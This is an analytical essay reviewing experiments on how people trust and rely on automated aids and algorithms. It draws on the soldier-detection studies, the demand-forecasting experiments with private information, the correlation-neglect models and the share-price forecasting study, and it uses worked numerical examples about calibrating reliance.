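The three experiments in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) bear most directly on the question. Students at Cameron University viewed slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present.

The 2001 report describes earlier experiments in which the same group used this task. Participants saw about 200 slides for roughly three quarters of a second each, and about half contained a soldier. They gave their answer, rated their confidence, and only then saw the output of a "contrast detector". At the end, some participants learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The researchers then offered 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials, and participants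 chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count.

Most participants chose their own decisions over the aid's, including 81% of those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate. When participants explained their choice in one of these experiments, 23% wrote that they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves. Moes, Knox and colleagues similarly found in 1999 that 67% of students ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. The stakes were low, though. A person who errs on 20% of slides and turns down an aid that errs on 10% loses an expected 50 cents in coupons.

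The 2003 studies examined what caused this distrust and what would remove it. At first, participants considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Dzindolet and colleagues report that the explanation increased both trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted". In the third study, participants with an inferior aid relied on it as often as participants with a superior one.

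The explanation restored trust in a reliable aid, as someone trying to reduce algorithm aversion would want, but it also restored trust in unreliable aids.

The equal use of inferior and superior aids is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means only that no difference was detected. If each kind of aid had 50 users and half of each group relied on it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 20 percentage points to either side of zero. Equal levels of reliance also don't imply equal increases. If people without the explanation had used both kinds of aid equally rarely, the explanation raised reliance on both by the same amount. If they had used inferior aids less, the explanation stopped them from favoring superior aids, which would be worse.

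The all-or-nothing choice also prevented participants from using an explanation in the best way, which is to overrule the aid on the kinds of slides where it tends to err and follow it on the rest. Lee and See report that people will still rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance, and that a large but constant error damages trust less than a small, unpredictable one. This is sensible when people can correct for the fault. The soldier task measures only whether an explanation makes people more willing to let the aid make all the decisions, so it could make an explanation look more harmful than it would be in ordinary use.

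The timing of the advice also matters. The same group ran a version of the task in which the aid, right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, gave its verdict before participants answered. Participants erred on 27% of the slides that the aid got wrong and 13% of those it got right, which the 2001 report interprets as more misuse than disuse. Students who reject a superior aid when choosing between its decisions and their own may therefore still follow its mistakes when they see its verdict first. The effect of an explanation might also differ between the two situations.

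All three of the 2003 studies used students at one university and a task that was probably new to them. Military analysts who inspect such images for a living might make better use of an explanation, or need it less. But following a wrong aid does harm in other tasks too. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, tested people on detecting conflicts between aircraft. Compared with having no aid, they were more accurate when the aid was correct and made more errors when it was incorrect. If an explanation makes people follow such an aid more readily without helping them spot its mistakes, it adds to these errors.

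### Errors as evidence of quality

People who cannot inspect how an aid works learn its quality largely from how often it is wrong. An explanation or other intervention that persuades them to give errors less weight could therefore raise reliance on poor aids, by making those aids harder to recognize.

Suppose that an aid is equally likely to be good, with errors in 10% of its answers, or poor, with errors in 40%. An error is four times as likely to come from the poor aid, so it multiplies the odds that the aid is poor by 4. A correct answer multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two thirds. Errors should therefore change people's minds more than successes do. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory task in which an automated aid helped them identify a picture they had seen before. The aid's failures did change their trust more than its successes. People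 can react this way without being biased against algorithms, so a stronger reaction to failure doesn't prove bias.

To see what discounting does, let w be the weight that a person gives to errors, with 1 as the correct weight. After ten answers, k of them wrong,

odds that the aid is poor = 4^(w × k) × (2/3)^(10 − k).

Suppose the good aid makes one error in its ten answers and the poor aid makes four, as expected from their error rates.

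| Weight given to each error | Confidence that the good aid is good | Confidence that the poor aid is good |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the correct weight (w = 2) | 71% | under 1% |
| Correct weight (w = 1) | 91% | 4% |
| Half the correct weight (w = ½) | 95% | 42% |
| None (w = 0) | 97% | 92% |

If people who weigh errors correctly start giving them half as much weight, their opinion of the good aid barely changes, but they become ten times as confident in the poor one because it makes more errors. An intervention that leads people to discount errors could therefore do more harm than one that raises reliance on both aids equally.

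The same halving helps people who give errors twice the weight they should. Their confidence in the good aid rises from 71% to 91%, and their confidence in the poor one stays below 5%. Whether discounting errors helps therefore depends on how people weigh them to begin with. The human-factors experiments and those on algorithm aversion both suggest that many people weigh errors too heavily. Participants in the soldier studies distrusted reliable aids after seeing errors, and Lee and See note that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it once they find it isn't.

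But people can also reject a good aid because they overrate their own ability. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. Discounting the aid's errors would not correct that bias. It might still raise reliance on the aid by adding a second misjudgement that offsets the first, but people could easily end up relying too much on a poor aid.

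If the problem is that people expect perfection, a safer remedy is to tell them how many errors to expect. Someone who hears that 10% of an aid's answers are wrong has no reason to be shocked by the first mistake, but should be suspicious if four of the first ten answers are wrong. Lee and See report that pilots who knew that a display's predictions of aircraft paths were not completely reliable found it easier to divide their attention properly between those predictions and the raw data.

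Lee and See point out that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often and so miss occasional faults, which lets their trust keep growing. An intervention that raises trust at the start could therefore make people slower to discover that an aid is poor, even if they would judge its errors correctly if they noticed them. Conversely, people who refuse to use a system may never learn that it has improved, particularly if they can observe it only while it is running, as with automation that controls a pump. This is a good reason to encourage people to try an algorithm, provided that they also see how it performs.

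One result in Lee and See's review is a reason to doubt that trusting people overlook more of an automated system's failures. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the automation's capability. The result compares people who already differed in their attitudes, so it cannot show what happens when an intervention makes the same person more trusting.

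### Does the argument apply to other interventions?

Reich and colleagues raised trust by telling people that an algorithm learns from its mistakes. This encourages people to discount errors, since a mistake the algorithm has learned from is weak evidence of how it performs now. Discounting errors is reasonable if the algorithm does improve with use. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which a machine returns to its former capability, from chronic ones, which reflect a lasting deficiency such as a software bug. Trust normally recovers after acute failures, but after chronic ones it declines until people understand the fault and learn to work around it. Telling people that an algorithm learns encourages them to treat all its failures as temporary. If the failures are chronic, people then miss the evidence that continued errors would otherwise have provided.

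If the algorithm is learning, its error rate should fall, but most users will not see enough answers to detect this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 30% to 20%, a user would need to score about 290 answers from before the improvement and as many from after it. Reich and colleagues gave participants at most a summary of the algorithm's record, so the results cannot show whether people notice when a promised improvement does not happen.

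Studies of trust after a malfunction do not necessarily show whether building trust also raises reliance on poor algorithms. One of the two driving-simulator experiments in *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) varied whether the automated car malfunctioned and how transparent the system was. That design combines an intervention with a difference in performance, but a malfunction during one drive is closer to an acute failure than to consistently performing worse than the user. Information that helps users keep warranted trust after one malfunction could also lead them to keep trusting a system that malfunctions repeatedly.

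By the argument from discounting, letting people adjust a poor algorithm's output should do less harm than giving them an explanation, because adjusting doesn't require them to excuse anything. Yet in the 2018 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, being able to adjust a model's forecasts also made people more tolerant of error. This may be because adjustment makes it harder to tell whether an error came from the model or the user. Suppose a model predicts a score of 60, the user changes it to 65, and the student scores 80. The user learns that the final forecast was 15 points off, but she has to work out for herself that the model was off by 20. Over many forecasts, she may credit the model with accuracy that came from her own corrections, or blame herself for its mistakes.

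On the other hand, people who adjust forecasts have to look at and judge each one, which could help them notice that the algorithm is poor. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which participants monitored an automated display of engine status while doing other tasks. Those who had to take over the monitoring for 10 minutes were substantially better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards. Changing a forecast by a few points demands much less than taking over monitoring, so the benefit may be smaller. An organisation that lets staff adjust an algorithm's forecasts could make errors easier to attribute by reporting the error of the original forecast alongside that of the adjusted one.

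## The view that the effect depends on what people are told about the algorithm

On a third view, the effect of an intervention depends on what people learn from it about the algorithm, so it may raise their trust in some predictions more than in others. If a company tells its buyers that a sales forecast draws on a lot of data, they have a reason to follow the forecast more closely for every product. If the company tells them that the forecast ignores advertising, they can follow it closely for products without an advertising campaign and depart from it for the others.

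*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026; first circulated as a working paper in 2022) reports the most direct test. The algorithm predicts from public features, which the person can also see. The person also sees a private feature, which helps the prediction but which the algorithm does not use. This feature changes the right answer a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others.

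### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

A sensible user would start from the algorithm's prediction and depart from it only as far as the private feature warrants. Balakrishnan and colleagues suspected that people do something simpler, which they call naïve advice-weighting. People make their own prediction and then average it with the algorithm's, using about the same weight each time:

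final prediction = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction.

Suppose an algorithm uses price and past sales to predict that two products will sell 100 units each. A buyer knows that one of them will feature in a promotion, which will add 40 units, so the best forecasts are 100 for the ordinary product and 140 for the promoted one. But she also reads too much into the past sales, which makes her own forecasts 20 units too high, so she predicts 120 and 160.

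| Weight on the algorithm | Forecast for the ordinary product | Forecast for the promoted product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 115 (15 too high) | 145 (5 too high) |
| 0.50 | 110 (10 too high) | 130 (10 too low) |
| 0.75 | 105 (5 too high) | 115 (25 too low) |

At a weight of 0.50, she follows the algorithm too little on the ordinary product and too much on the promoted one. An intervention that raises her weight to 0.75 for both products halves the first error but more than doubles the second. No single weight suits both products, but she could get both right by starting with the algorithm's figure of 100 and adding 40 when there is a promotion.

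The same trade-off can be written for many products at once. Let s be the average squared error that the buyer makes in reading the public features, and m the average squared effect of the private feature, which the algorithm misses. If the algorithm reads the public features perfectly, and the buyer's misreadings are as often too high as too low, then

average squared error = (1 − w)² × s + w² × m.

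This is the error compared with the best forecast that anyone could make from both kinds of feature. It is smallest at

w = s ÷ (s + m).

Here s and m are also the squared errors of the buyer and the algorithm, respectively, when each works alone. The best constant weight on the algorithm is higher the more accurate the algorithm is relative to its user, and a uniform rise in reliance helps until the weight reaches that level.

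If the buyer's misreadings are typically 20 units and one product in ten has a promotion worth 40, then s is 400, m is 160 and the best constant weight is 0.71. A buyer who gives the algorithm a weight of 0.3 has a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 14.5 units. Raising her weight to 0.71 on every product reduces that to 10.7, so the defenders of a uniform rise are right that she gains. But if she gave the algorithm a weight of 1 on ordinary products and 0.2 on promoted ones, her typical error would be 5.7.

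### Two facts about the same algorithm

In their first experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed people online an algorithm's predictions of demand for 20 products and asked them to make their own. Participants tended towards giving the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, and this raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

In the second experiment, with 521 participants, one group learned which feature the algorithm used, one learned the size of its training data set, and one learned neither. Nobody learned how the algorithm turned its feature into a prediction, so it remained a black box. A regression in the working paper gives the average weight each group put on the algorithm.

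| What participants learned | Weight where private information mattered little | Weight where it mattered much | Difference | Mean of the two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| The feature the algorithm used | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| The size of its training set | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

Even without disclosure, people gave the algorithm somewhat more weight where they had little to add. Naming the feature tripled that difference. It raised the weight by 0.08 where the algorithm deserved more, lowered it by 0.10 where it deserved less, and cut prediction error by 25%.

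The mean weight barely changed, so the gain in accuracy cannot have come from heavier use of the algorithm. By contrast, in the experiments where Dietvorst and colleagues let people adjust a model's forecasts, accuracy improved because more people used the model.

Participants still used the algorithm too little in cases where private information hardly matters and the algorithm uses the public feature better than people do. The best weight on the algorithm in these cases is close to 1, but participants who knew the feature gave the algorithm a weight of 0.45. Much of the remaining error may therefore be ordinary algorithm aversion, which other interventions might reduce if they targeted only these cases.

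### Did the size of the training set raise reliance uniformly?

Balakrishnan and colleagues describe the effect of the training-set information as a uniform increase in following the algorithm. The data support only half of the contrast this implies, in which one disclosure helps people tell good advice from bad and the other only makes them more compliant.

The estimated rise in weight is 0.025, with a standard error of 0.034. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.09, so the training-set information may have had no effect. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a rise as small as 0.025 would need about 15 times as many participants. The interval excludes a large rise. On this evidence, telling people the size of the training set is a weak way to reduce aversion, so we can learn little from it about how a strong intervention would affect cases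 where people should rely less on the algorithm.

Saying that the effect is uniform is also a claim about the interaction. The weight rose by 0.02 on both sorts of case, but two small and uncertain changes can match by chance. Only half of the contrast still holds, which is that people distinguished the two sorts of case much better when they knew the feature than when they knew the size of the training set.

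This design is also limited because it does not vary the algorithm's overall quality. It varies how useful the algorithm is from case to case, because only some forecasts leave out something important. Telling people the name of a feature shows them what information an algorithm lacks, but not how well it uses the information it has.

Suppose that a poor algorithm predicts 100 for both products, when the right forecasts are 150 for the ordinary product and 190 for the promoted one, and that the buyer's own forecasts are correct. If learning the feature changes her weights as it did in the experiment, her forecast for the ordinary product moves 4 units further from the truth, because she follows the algorithm more where she thinks she has nothing to add. Her forecast for the promoted product moves 9 units closer. Learning the feature therefore protects her from a poor algorithm only where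 she has private information. If the small rise in reliance from the training-set information is real, it would make both forecasts slightly worse.

In principle, the size of the training set is the more useful fact for choosing between algorithms, since one trained on 50 products usually deserves less trust than one trained on 50,000. To test whether people use it this way, researchers would have to give some participants an algorithm trained on many products and others one trained on few, and tell each group the number.

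### Asking only for the correction

People who know which feature an algorithm uses still have to work out how far to depart from its prediction. In their third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to stop people from averaging and have them use only their private information to decide how far to depart. This cut prediction error by 34%, compared with 25% from naming the feature. The two figures come from separate experiments, so comparing them is only a rough guide to which works better.

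An earlier paper, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, explains why the approach should help. It considers organisations that use people's judgement as an input to an algorithm. They could ask for a complete forecast, or only for how much the algorithm should adjust its own forecast to account for information that the person has and the algorithm lacks. The paper proves, for simplified models, that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions because people's judgements contain random error. In the example of the promoted product, the buyer's complete forecast of 160 combines a useful 40 units with a misreading of 20, and nobody who sees only the total can separate them. If the company asks her only for the effect of the promotion, her answer doesn't include the misreading.

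This differs from letting people adjust a forecast by up to a fixed amount, which Dietvorst and colleagues tested. A buyer who may change every forecast by up to 10 units can act on her misreadings as easily as she can account for the promotion, and she cannot add the full 40 units when she needs to.

People may make the same mistake with cases unlike those an algorithm learned from. An algorithm can predict well for typical cases but badly for unusual ones, where it has to extrapolate, so people should correct it more on the unusual cases. *Warnings and Endorsements* hypothesizes that people's adjustments are too similar for typical and unusual cases. If so, constant weighting is part of a broader tendency to correct algorithms by about the same amount in every case.

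### When advice adds to what a person already knows

Naming a feature helps people see what they know that the algorithm does not. They also need to recognise how much of the algorithm's advice they already know. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse this with a mathematical model of a person who combines an AI system's recommendation, perhaps badly, with her own information.

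They split the effect of the advice on accuracy into two parts:

gain from advice = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty.

The marginal value of advice is how much it would improve the decisions of a perfect reasoner who already knew what the person knows. The behavioural penalty is what she loses by using the advice imperfectly. Advice makes her decisions worse whenever the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

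An AI system's accuracy on its own can be a poor guide to how much it helps the person using it. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and they draw on separate evidence. If one flags a patient and the other's result is unknown, the probability of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, it is 83.1%. The AI system would therefore be valuable to this doctor even though it would be almost useless alone. Conversely, an accurate system that reads the same X-ray as an expert may help a novice but add almost nothing for the expert.

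To measure this, the model treats the evidence as a large pool of separate clues, of which the person has some and the AI system has some. The overlap coefficient is

λ = clues that both have ÷ all the clues the AI has.

The most important mistake in the model is correlation neglect, treating the AI's advice as independent of one's own information when the two share evidence. A doctor who makes this mistake takes the program's matching conclusion as confirmation of her own, even though it is partly based on a test result she has already considered.

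Suppose that a doctor estimates a quantity by averaging ten equally good clues, each with a squared error of 1 on average. Her own average squared error is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.100. A program averages four clues, three of which she already has. If she treats all of these as fourteen separate clues, seven of hers count once, three count twice and the program's new one counts once. Her average squared error becomes

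(7 × 1² + 3 × 2² + 1 × 1²) ÷ 14² = 20 ÷ 196 = 0.102,

so the advice has made her slightly worse, although it contained something new. With the best possible weight on the program's average, her error would have been 0.097. The marginal value of the advice was therefore about 0.003 and the penalty about 0.005. If only one of the program's four clues had been among hers, her error would have fallen to 0.082, despite the double counting.

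For someone who relies on nothing but her clues, the model implies that advice does harm when

number of AI clues < (2λ − 1) × number of the person's clues.

If a person has ten clues and shares three quarters of the program's clues, the limit is five, and the program must have more clues than that to reduce her error. A program with four clues increases her error. One with eight clues, six of them shared, reduces it to 0.093. If she shares less than half of the program's clues, the limit is negative, so the advice helps even if she counts the shared clues twice.

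Amin and colleagues argue that overlap within a field should stay about the same as AI systems improve, provided the systems keep drawing on the same sources. Where overlap is moderate, then, a weak system harms its users and a stronger one helps them. As the system improves further, it eventually does better alone than with a user who still double-counts. Where overlap is high, they find that the best arrangement is always for either the person or the AI to decide alone.

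### Correct trust and wrong weights

The doctor in this model knows exactly how accurate the program is, but she still gives it too much weight. With ten clues of her own and four from the program, she gives its average a weight of 4 ÷ 14, or 29%. The best weight is 12.5% when three of the program's clues are also hers, and 25% when only one is. When three clues are shared, a colleague who distrusted the program and gave it 12.5% would make better decisions than she does. Persuading that colleague to trust the program more could then do harm, even if everything the colleague was told about its accuracy was true.

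Telling the doctor which clues the program uses would help her more. If she knows it averaged four clues, three of which she already has, she can subtract those three and recover the fourth. She then has eleven separate clues and an average squared error of 1 ÷ 11, or 0.091, compared with 0.097 if she weighted the program's average correctly without knowing what went into it.

The model leaves out a main reason why algorithms help. It compares the assisted person with someone who makes perfect use of her own information. Real people use their information imperfectly, which is why the formulas that Grove and Meehl reviewed could match or beat clinicians who had the same data. The algorithm in the product experiments likewise used only a feature that participants could see, so it would seem to have nothing to offer if we considered only the data it shared with them.

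The mathematics can accommodate this if the doctor's information means her estimate, including its mistakes, as Amin and colleagues allow. In its general definition, λ measures how much the AI's errors vary with the person's. A doctor and a program can read the same chart and make unrelated errors because only the doctor gets tired. The program would then add a lot to her estimate. A list of features shows which data the two share but not whether they misread it in the same way, and the doctor needs to know both to give the program's estimate the right weight.

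### Evidence from radiologists and fact-checkers

Correlation neglect has some empirical support. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in an experiment that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated them as statistically independent of their own information.

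The two mistakes can partly cancel, because double-counting shared evidence gives the AI too much weight. An intervention that corrected only the underweighting would leave the double counting with nothing to offset it, and its net effect would depend on which mistake was larger in a given case. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, so a modest uniform increase in that weight might well help them on average. It would help least in cases where they and the AI were looking at the same evidence. Unless the mistakes can be corrected, Agarwal and colleagues recommend assigning each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and seldom to both.

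In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a study of fact-checking with AI, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) attribute people's weak response to the AI's predictions more to overconfidence in their own information than to doubts about the AI. That would fit the weak effect of the training-set information in the product experiment, since facts about an algorithm's training do not correct people's overconfidence in their own knowledge. The name of the algorithm's feature is relevant to that overconfidence because it lets people see when their own knowledge adds nothing. The explanation is plausible, but nobody measured participants' confidence in a way that would test it across the two tasks.

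### When people overrate what they know

Telling people which features an algorithm uses could also cause errors if they are overconfident. In the product experiments, the private feature did improve predictions on some cases, but at work people may wrongly believe that they know something useful.

Suppose the buyer expects a promotion to add 40 units, but it adds none. The algorithm correctly forecasts 100, while she forecasts 160 because of the promotion and her usual misreading. If she gives the two forecasts equal weight, she predicts 130. If she instead learns that the algorithm ignores promotions, and she adds 40 to its forecast, she predicts 140. Disclosure has given her a better reason to override the algorithm, but her override is wrong. An organisation could limit this problem by recording how much each type of correction has improved past forecasts and sharing the results with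 its staff.

People may also misread what a disclosure leaves out. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies an algorithm that shows the user a selection of a case's features, when the designer may not know what private information the user has. This matters little for sophisticated users, who draw the right inferences from which features were selected, because a selection that is best for someone without private information also gives the best worst-case result over everything the user might privately know. The guarantee fails for users who update their beliefs naively. The people in the product experiments, who averaged with a nearly constant weight, resemble the naive users more than the sophisticated ones, so designers can't assume that a disclosure will work equally well whatever people know.

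It is uncertain how far the benefit of naming a feature extends to other tasks. In the bicycle experiment by Bohlen and colleagues, participants saw graphs of which factors a model used and how it used them. The graphs had no detectable effect on use of the model or on accuracy. But those participants had little or no information that the model lacked, so the result does not contradict the product experiments. The product task was also unusually simple, because the algorithm's information and the person's differed by one feature. A medical program may use hundreds of features, some of which overlap with what a doctor has noticed but cannot name. A fair test in medicine would include some patients about whom doctors know something extra and others about whom they do not, and measure whether listing the features changes doctors' reliance on the program in opposite directions for the two groups.

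## Do people rely less on an algorithm they know to be inaccurate?

Knowing which feature an algorithm ignores helps people decide when to depart from its predictions. They need to know both its accuracy and their own to decide whether to use it at all. People rely less on an inaccurate algorithm in experiments that give them this information, but telling them the algorithm's error rate has little effect until they can compare it with their own.

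### Forecasting share prices

In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024) had 288 students at Osaka University forecast share prices online. Participants saw ten graphs, each showing a year of closing prices for an unnamed American company, and forecast the price 30 days after each graph ended. They then saw an algorithm's forecasts for the same graphs and entered their final forecasts. Their bonus depended on the accuracy of one randomly chosen final forecast.

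Every participant did two tasks, in random order and with different graphs. In one, they had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's for each graph. In the other, they could enter any number. About half of the participants had a good algorithm, with an average error of about 4.9%, and the rest had a poor one, with an average error of about 18.4%. They learned their algorithm's average error beforehand.

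A third of the participants went straight to these tasks. Another third first practised on ten other graphs and then learned how large their own errors had been. The remaining third also practised, but learned how large both their own errors and the algorithm's had been. People were off by about 8% on average during practice, so the good algorithm was more accurate than they were and the poor one was much less accurate.

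The table shows the average weight people put on the algorithm's forecast. In the choosing task, this is the share of graphs for which they chose that forecast.

| | Weight on good algorithm | Weight on poor algorithm | Difference | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing, no practice | 0.624 | 0.476 | 0.148 | 0.550 |
| Choosing, knew own errors | 0.481 | 0.198 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Choosing, knew both sets of errors | 0.552 | 0.277 | 0.275 | 0.415 |
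| Adjusting, no practice | 0.515 | 0.469 | 0.046 | 0.492 |
| Adjusting, knew own errors | 0.435 | 0.171 | 0.264 | 0.303 |
| Adjusting, knew both sets of errors | 0.482 | 0.168 | 0.314 | 0.325 |

Participants who had not practised and could adjust freely gave the two algorithms nearly the same weight, although one had almost four times the stated error of the other. The difference in weight, 0.046, was not significant, but its 95% confidence interval (calculated from the tests Tse and colleagues report) runs from about −0.06 to 0.16, so participants may have distinguished between the algorithms to some extent. In the choosing task, they chose the good algorithm significantly more often, but still chose the poor one almost half the time.

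### Why the stated error meant so little

Someone who has never forecast a share price cannot tell whether an error of 18.4% is large. After each task, participants rated their own accuracy against the algorithm's on a scale from −5 to 5, where negative numbers meant that the algorithm was better. Participants who had the poor algorithm and no practice gave an average rating of −0.7 after the choosing task, so they thought the algorithm was slightly better than they were, even though its error was more than twice that typical of students in the practice rounds. Participants who had learned their own errors rated themselves as more accurate than the algorithm, with an average of 1.2.

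With the good algorithm, the rating rose from −1.0 among people who had not practised to −0.6 among those who had learned their own errors. Tse and colleagues infer that the people who had not practised expected to be less accurate than they were.

In the choosing task, participants who had learned that the good algorithm outperformed them used it less than those who had not practised. Tse and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but the lower use may be reasonable. If a student expects to be off by 15% and discovers that she is off by 8%, the algorithm's advantage over her is about 3 percentage points, not 10. She should still use it for most graphs, but she could reasonably use it somewhat less than before. The final forecasts of participants who had learned their own errors were also not significantly worse than those of participants who had not practised.

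### Practice lowered reliance and improved discrimination

Tse and colleagues varied both practice and the quality of the algorithm, which gave them the four groups needed to distinguish better reliance from greater reliance. In the choosing task, learning one's own errors lowered the weight on the good algorithm by 0.143 and the weight on the poor one by 0.278, an interaction of 0.135 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.25). In the adjusting task, the weight fell by a non-significant 0.080 on the good algorithm and by 0.298 on the poor one, an interaction of 0.218 (interval roughly 0.09 to 0.35). Both intervals again come from the paper's reported tests.

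In both tasks, practice made people better at telling the algorithms apart but reduced their average reliance on them. If the researchers had tested only the good algorithm, practice would have looked like a mistake, because it made people less willing to use an algorithm that forecast better than they did.

Seeing the algorithm's practice errors as well made less difference. The poor algorithm did better than usual on the practice graphs, where it was off by 10.1% instead of 18.4%, while the good one did slightly worse, at 5.9% instead of 4.9%. In the choosing task, participants who saw these results used the poor algorithm for 28% of graphs, compared with 20% for those who knew only their own errors. They were right that it had done better than its stated record, but ten graphs were a poor guide to its usual performance. In the adjusting task, participants did not give the poor algorithm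 more weight, and the weight they gave the good one did not change significantly in either task.

### Free adjustment did not raise reliance

In the 2018 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, many more people used a good model when they could adjust its forecasts. In Osaka, by contrast, the average weight in every row of the table was lower when people could enter any number than when they had to choose.

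This is not a clean test of whether letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts reduces their aversion to it. Tse and colleagues warn against comparing the two tasks because the graphs differed as well as the rules. The choosing task also gave people more control than participants in the 2018 study had if they could not adjust the model. Those participants had to decide in advance whether to use the model for all 20 forecasts, while the students in Osaka saw each forecast before accepting or rejecting it. Being able to change the forecast as well may have added little to the students' sense of control.

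### What relying on the poor algorithm cost

Giving some weight to a worse forecaster can improve accuracy, because averaging can cancel errors. If a person's typical error is 8.1%, an algorithm's is 18.4% and the two err independently, the formula for the best constant weight gives the algorithm 8.1² ÷ (8.1² + 18.4²), or 0.16. Participants who knew their own errors and could adjust freely gave the poor algorithm a weight of 0.17. But forecasts of the same share price do not err independently, because an unexpected jump makes them all wrong in the same direction. The best weight was therefore probably lower, and these participants' final forecasts were significantly less accurate than their first ones.

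Among participants in the choosing task who had practised and knew their own errors, the good algorithm reduced average error by 0.64 percentage points, from 6.75% to 6.11%. The poor algorithm raised it by 1.27 points, from 6.55% to 7.82%, although participants used it less than half as often. The poor algorithm had the larger effect because it was much less accurate than the participants, while the good one was only slightly more accurate.

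Suppose such people encounter good and poor algorithms in some mixture and always know the average error of the one they are using. By the break-even condition for unequal gains and losses, having an algorithm helps them on average only if the share of good ones exceeds

1.27 ÷ (0.64 + 1.27) = 0.66.

About two in three algorithms must therefore be good. The same calculation gives 54% for participants who also saw the algorithm's practice errors. Both figures are rough, and Tse and colleagues do not calculate them.

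An intervention that raised reliance on both algorithms equally would be harder to justify, because it could harm even people who already rely much less on a poor algorithm than on a good one. Participants who knew their own errors reduced their error by 0.64 points by using the good algorithm for 48% of graphs, and increased it by 1.27 by using the poor one for 20%. If every additional use had the same average effect, using each algorithm for another 10% of graphs would reduce error by 0.13 points with the good algorithm and increase it by 0.64 with the poor one. About five in six algorithms would then have to be good for the extra reliance to reduce error overall. The assumption may be wrong, because people may already have accepted the forecasts that looked most sensible, and the remaining ones could be better or worse.

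The experiment doesn't show whether people would keep over-relying on poor algorithms. Participants received no feedback during the main tasks, and Tse and colleagues suggest that over-reliance might fade as people learned how the algorithms performed. They also suggest that people might refuse to pay for a poor algorithm's advice, which was free in the experiment. The instructions asked participants to imagine themselves as financial advisers whose company had created the algorithm, which could have encouraged them to use it. But in a further set of experiments without this story, reliance was higher in one group and the same in the others.

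### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

An organisation can tell people how accurate an algorithm was in tests, but the algorithm may do worse when they use it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied what happens when an algorithm's stated accuracy differs from the accuracy people observe. Participants recruited online in the United States read about people who had been on speed dates and predicted whether each person wanted to see their date again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Halfway through the 40 predictions, they learned how accurate they and the model had been.

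In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw the same predictions from a model. Some read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier cases, while others read nothing about its accuracy. These figures were true because the researchers had built four models, one with each accuracy rate, that made the same predictions on all 40 cases.

Before the feedback, people who had read one of the two higher accuracy figures switched to the model's answer more often than the others. The stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched. After everyone learned that the model had been right in 80% of the first 20 cases, the stated accuracy explained 1.4%, which was still significant. Offering some participants 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

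The second experiment tested whether people would disregard a stated accuracy that turned out to be wrong. The 757 participants were told that a model was either 60% or 90% accurate, and it was then right in either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases. Once people knew that the model had been right only 55% of the time, the stated accuracy no longer had a significant effect on how much they followed it. When the model had been right every time, people who had been told 90% still followed it more than those who had been told 60%.

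In a third experiment with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%, and the observed accuracy was 55%, 80% or 100%. Participants who had seen the model do better followed it more, whatever its stated accuracy. But this time the stated accuracy also affected reliance when the model had been right in only 55% of cases. Yin and colleagues suspect this was because the two stated figures were further apart than in the second experiment. An exaggerated claim can therefore still affect people who have seen evidence against it, although they rely on the model less after seeing it perform badly.

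People can also judge an algorithm's accuracy without reading figures. Yin and colleagues describe experiments by Yu and others in which people worked with an automated system that looked for faulty items on a simulated production line. Their trust in it came to match how often it was right. Tse and colleagues recount a similar finding by Madhavan and Wiegmann in 2007, that people screening luggage X-rays relied more on an accurate aid than on an inaccurate one.

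But a short trial can mislead people about a model's quality. Although every model in the third experiment by Yin and colleagues was right in 80% of the last 20 cases, people who had seen their model do badly in the first 20 then followed its advice less than people who had seen theirs do well. A bad start can happen by chance, because about one user in eleven will see a model that is right 80% of the time get 13 or fewer of its first 20 cases right.

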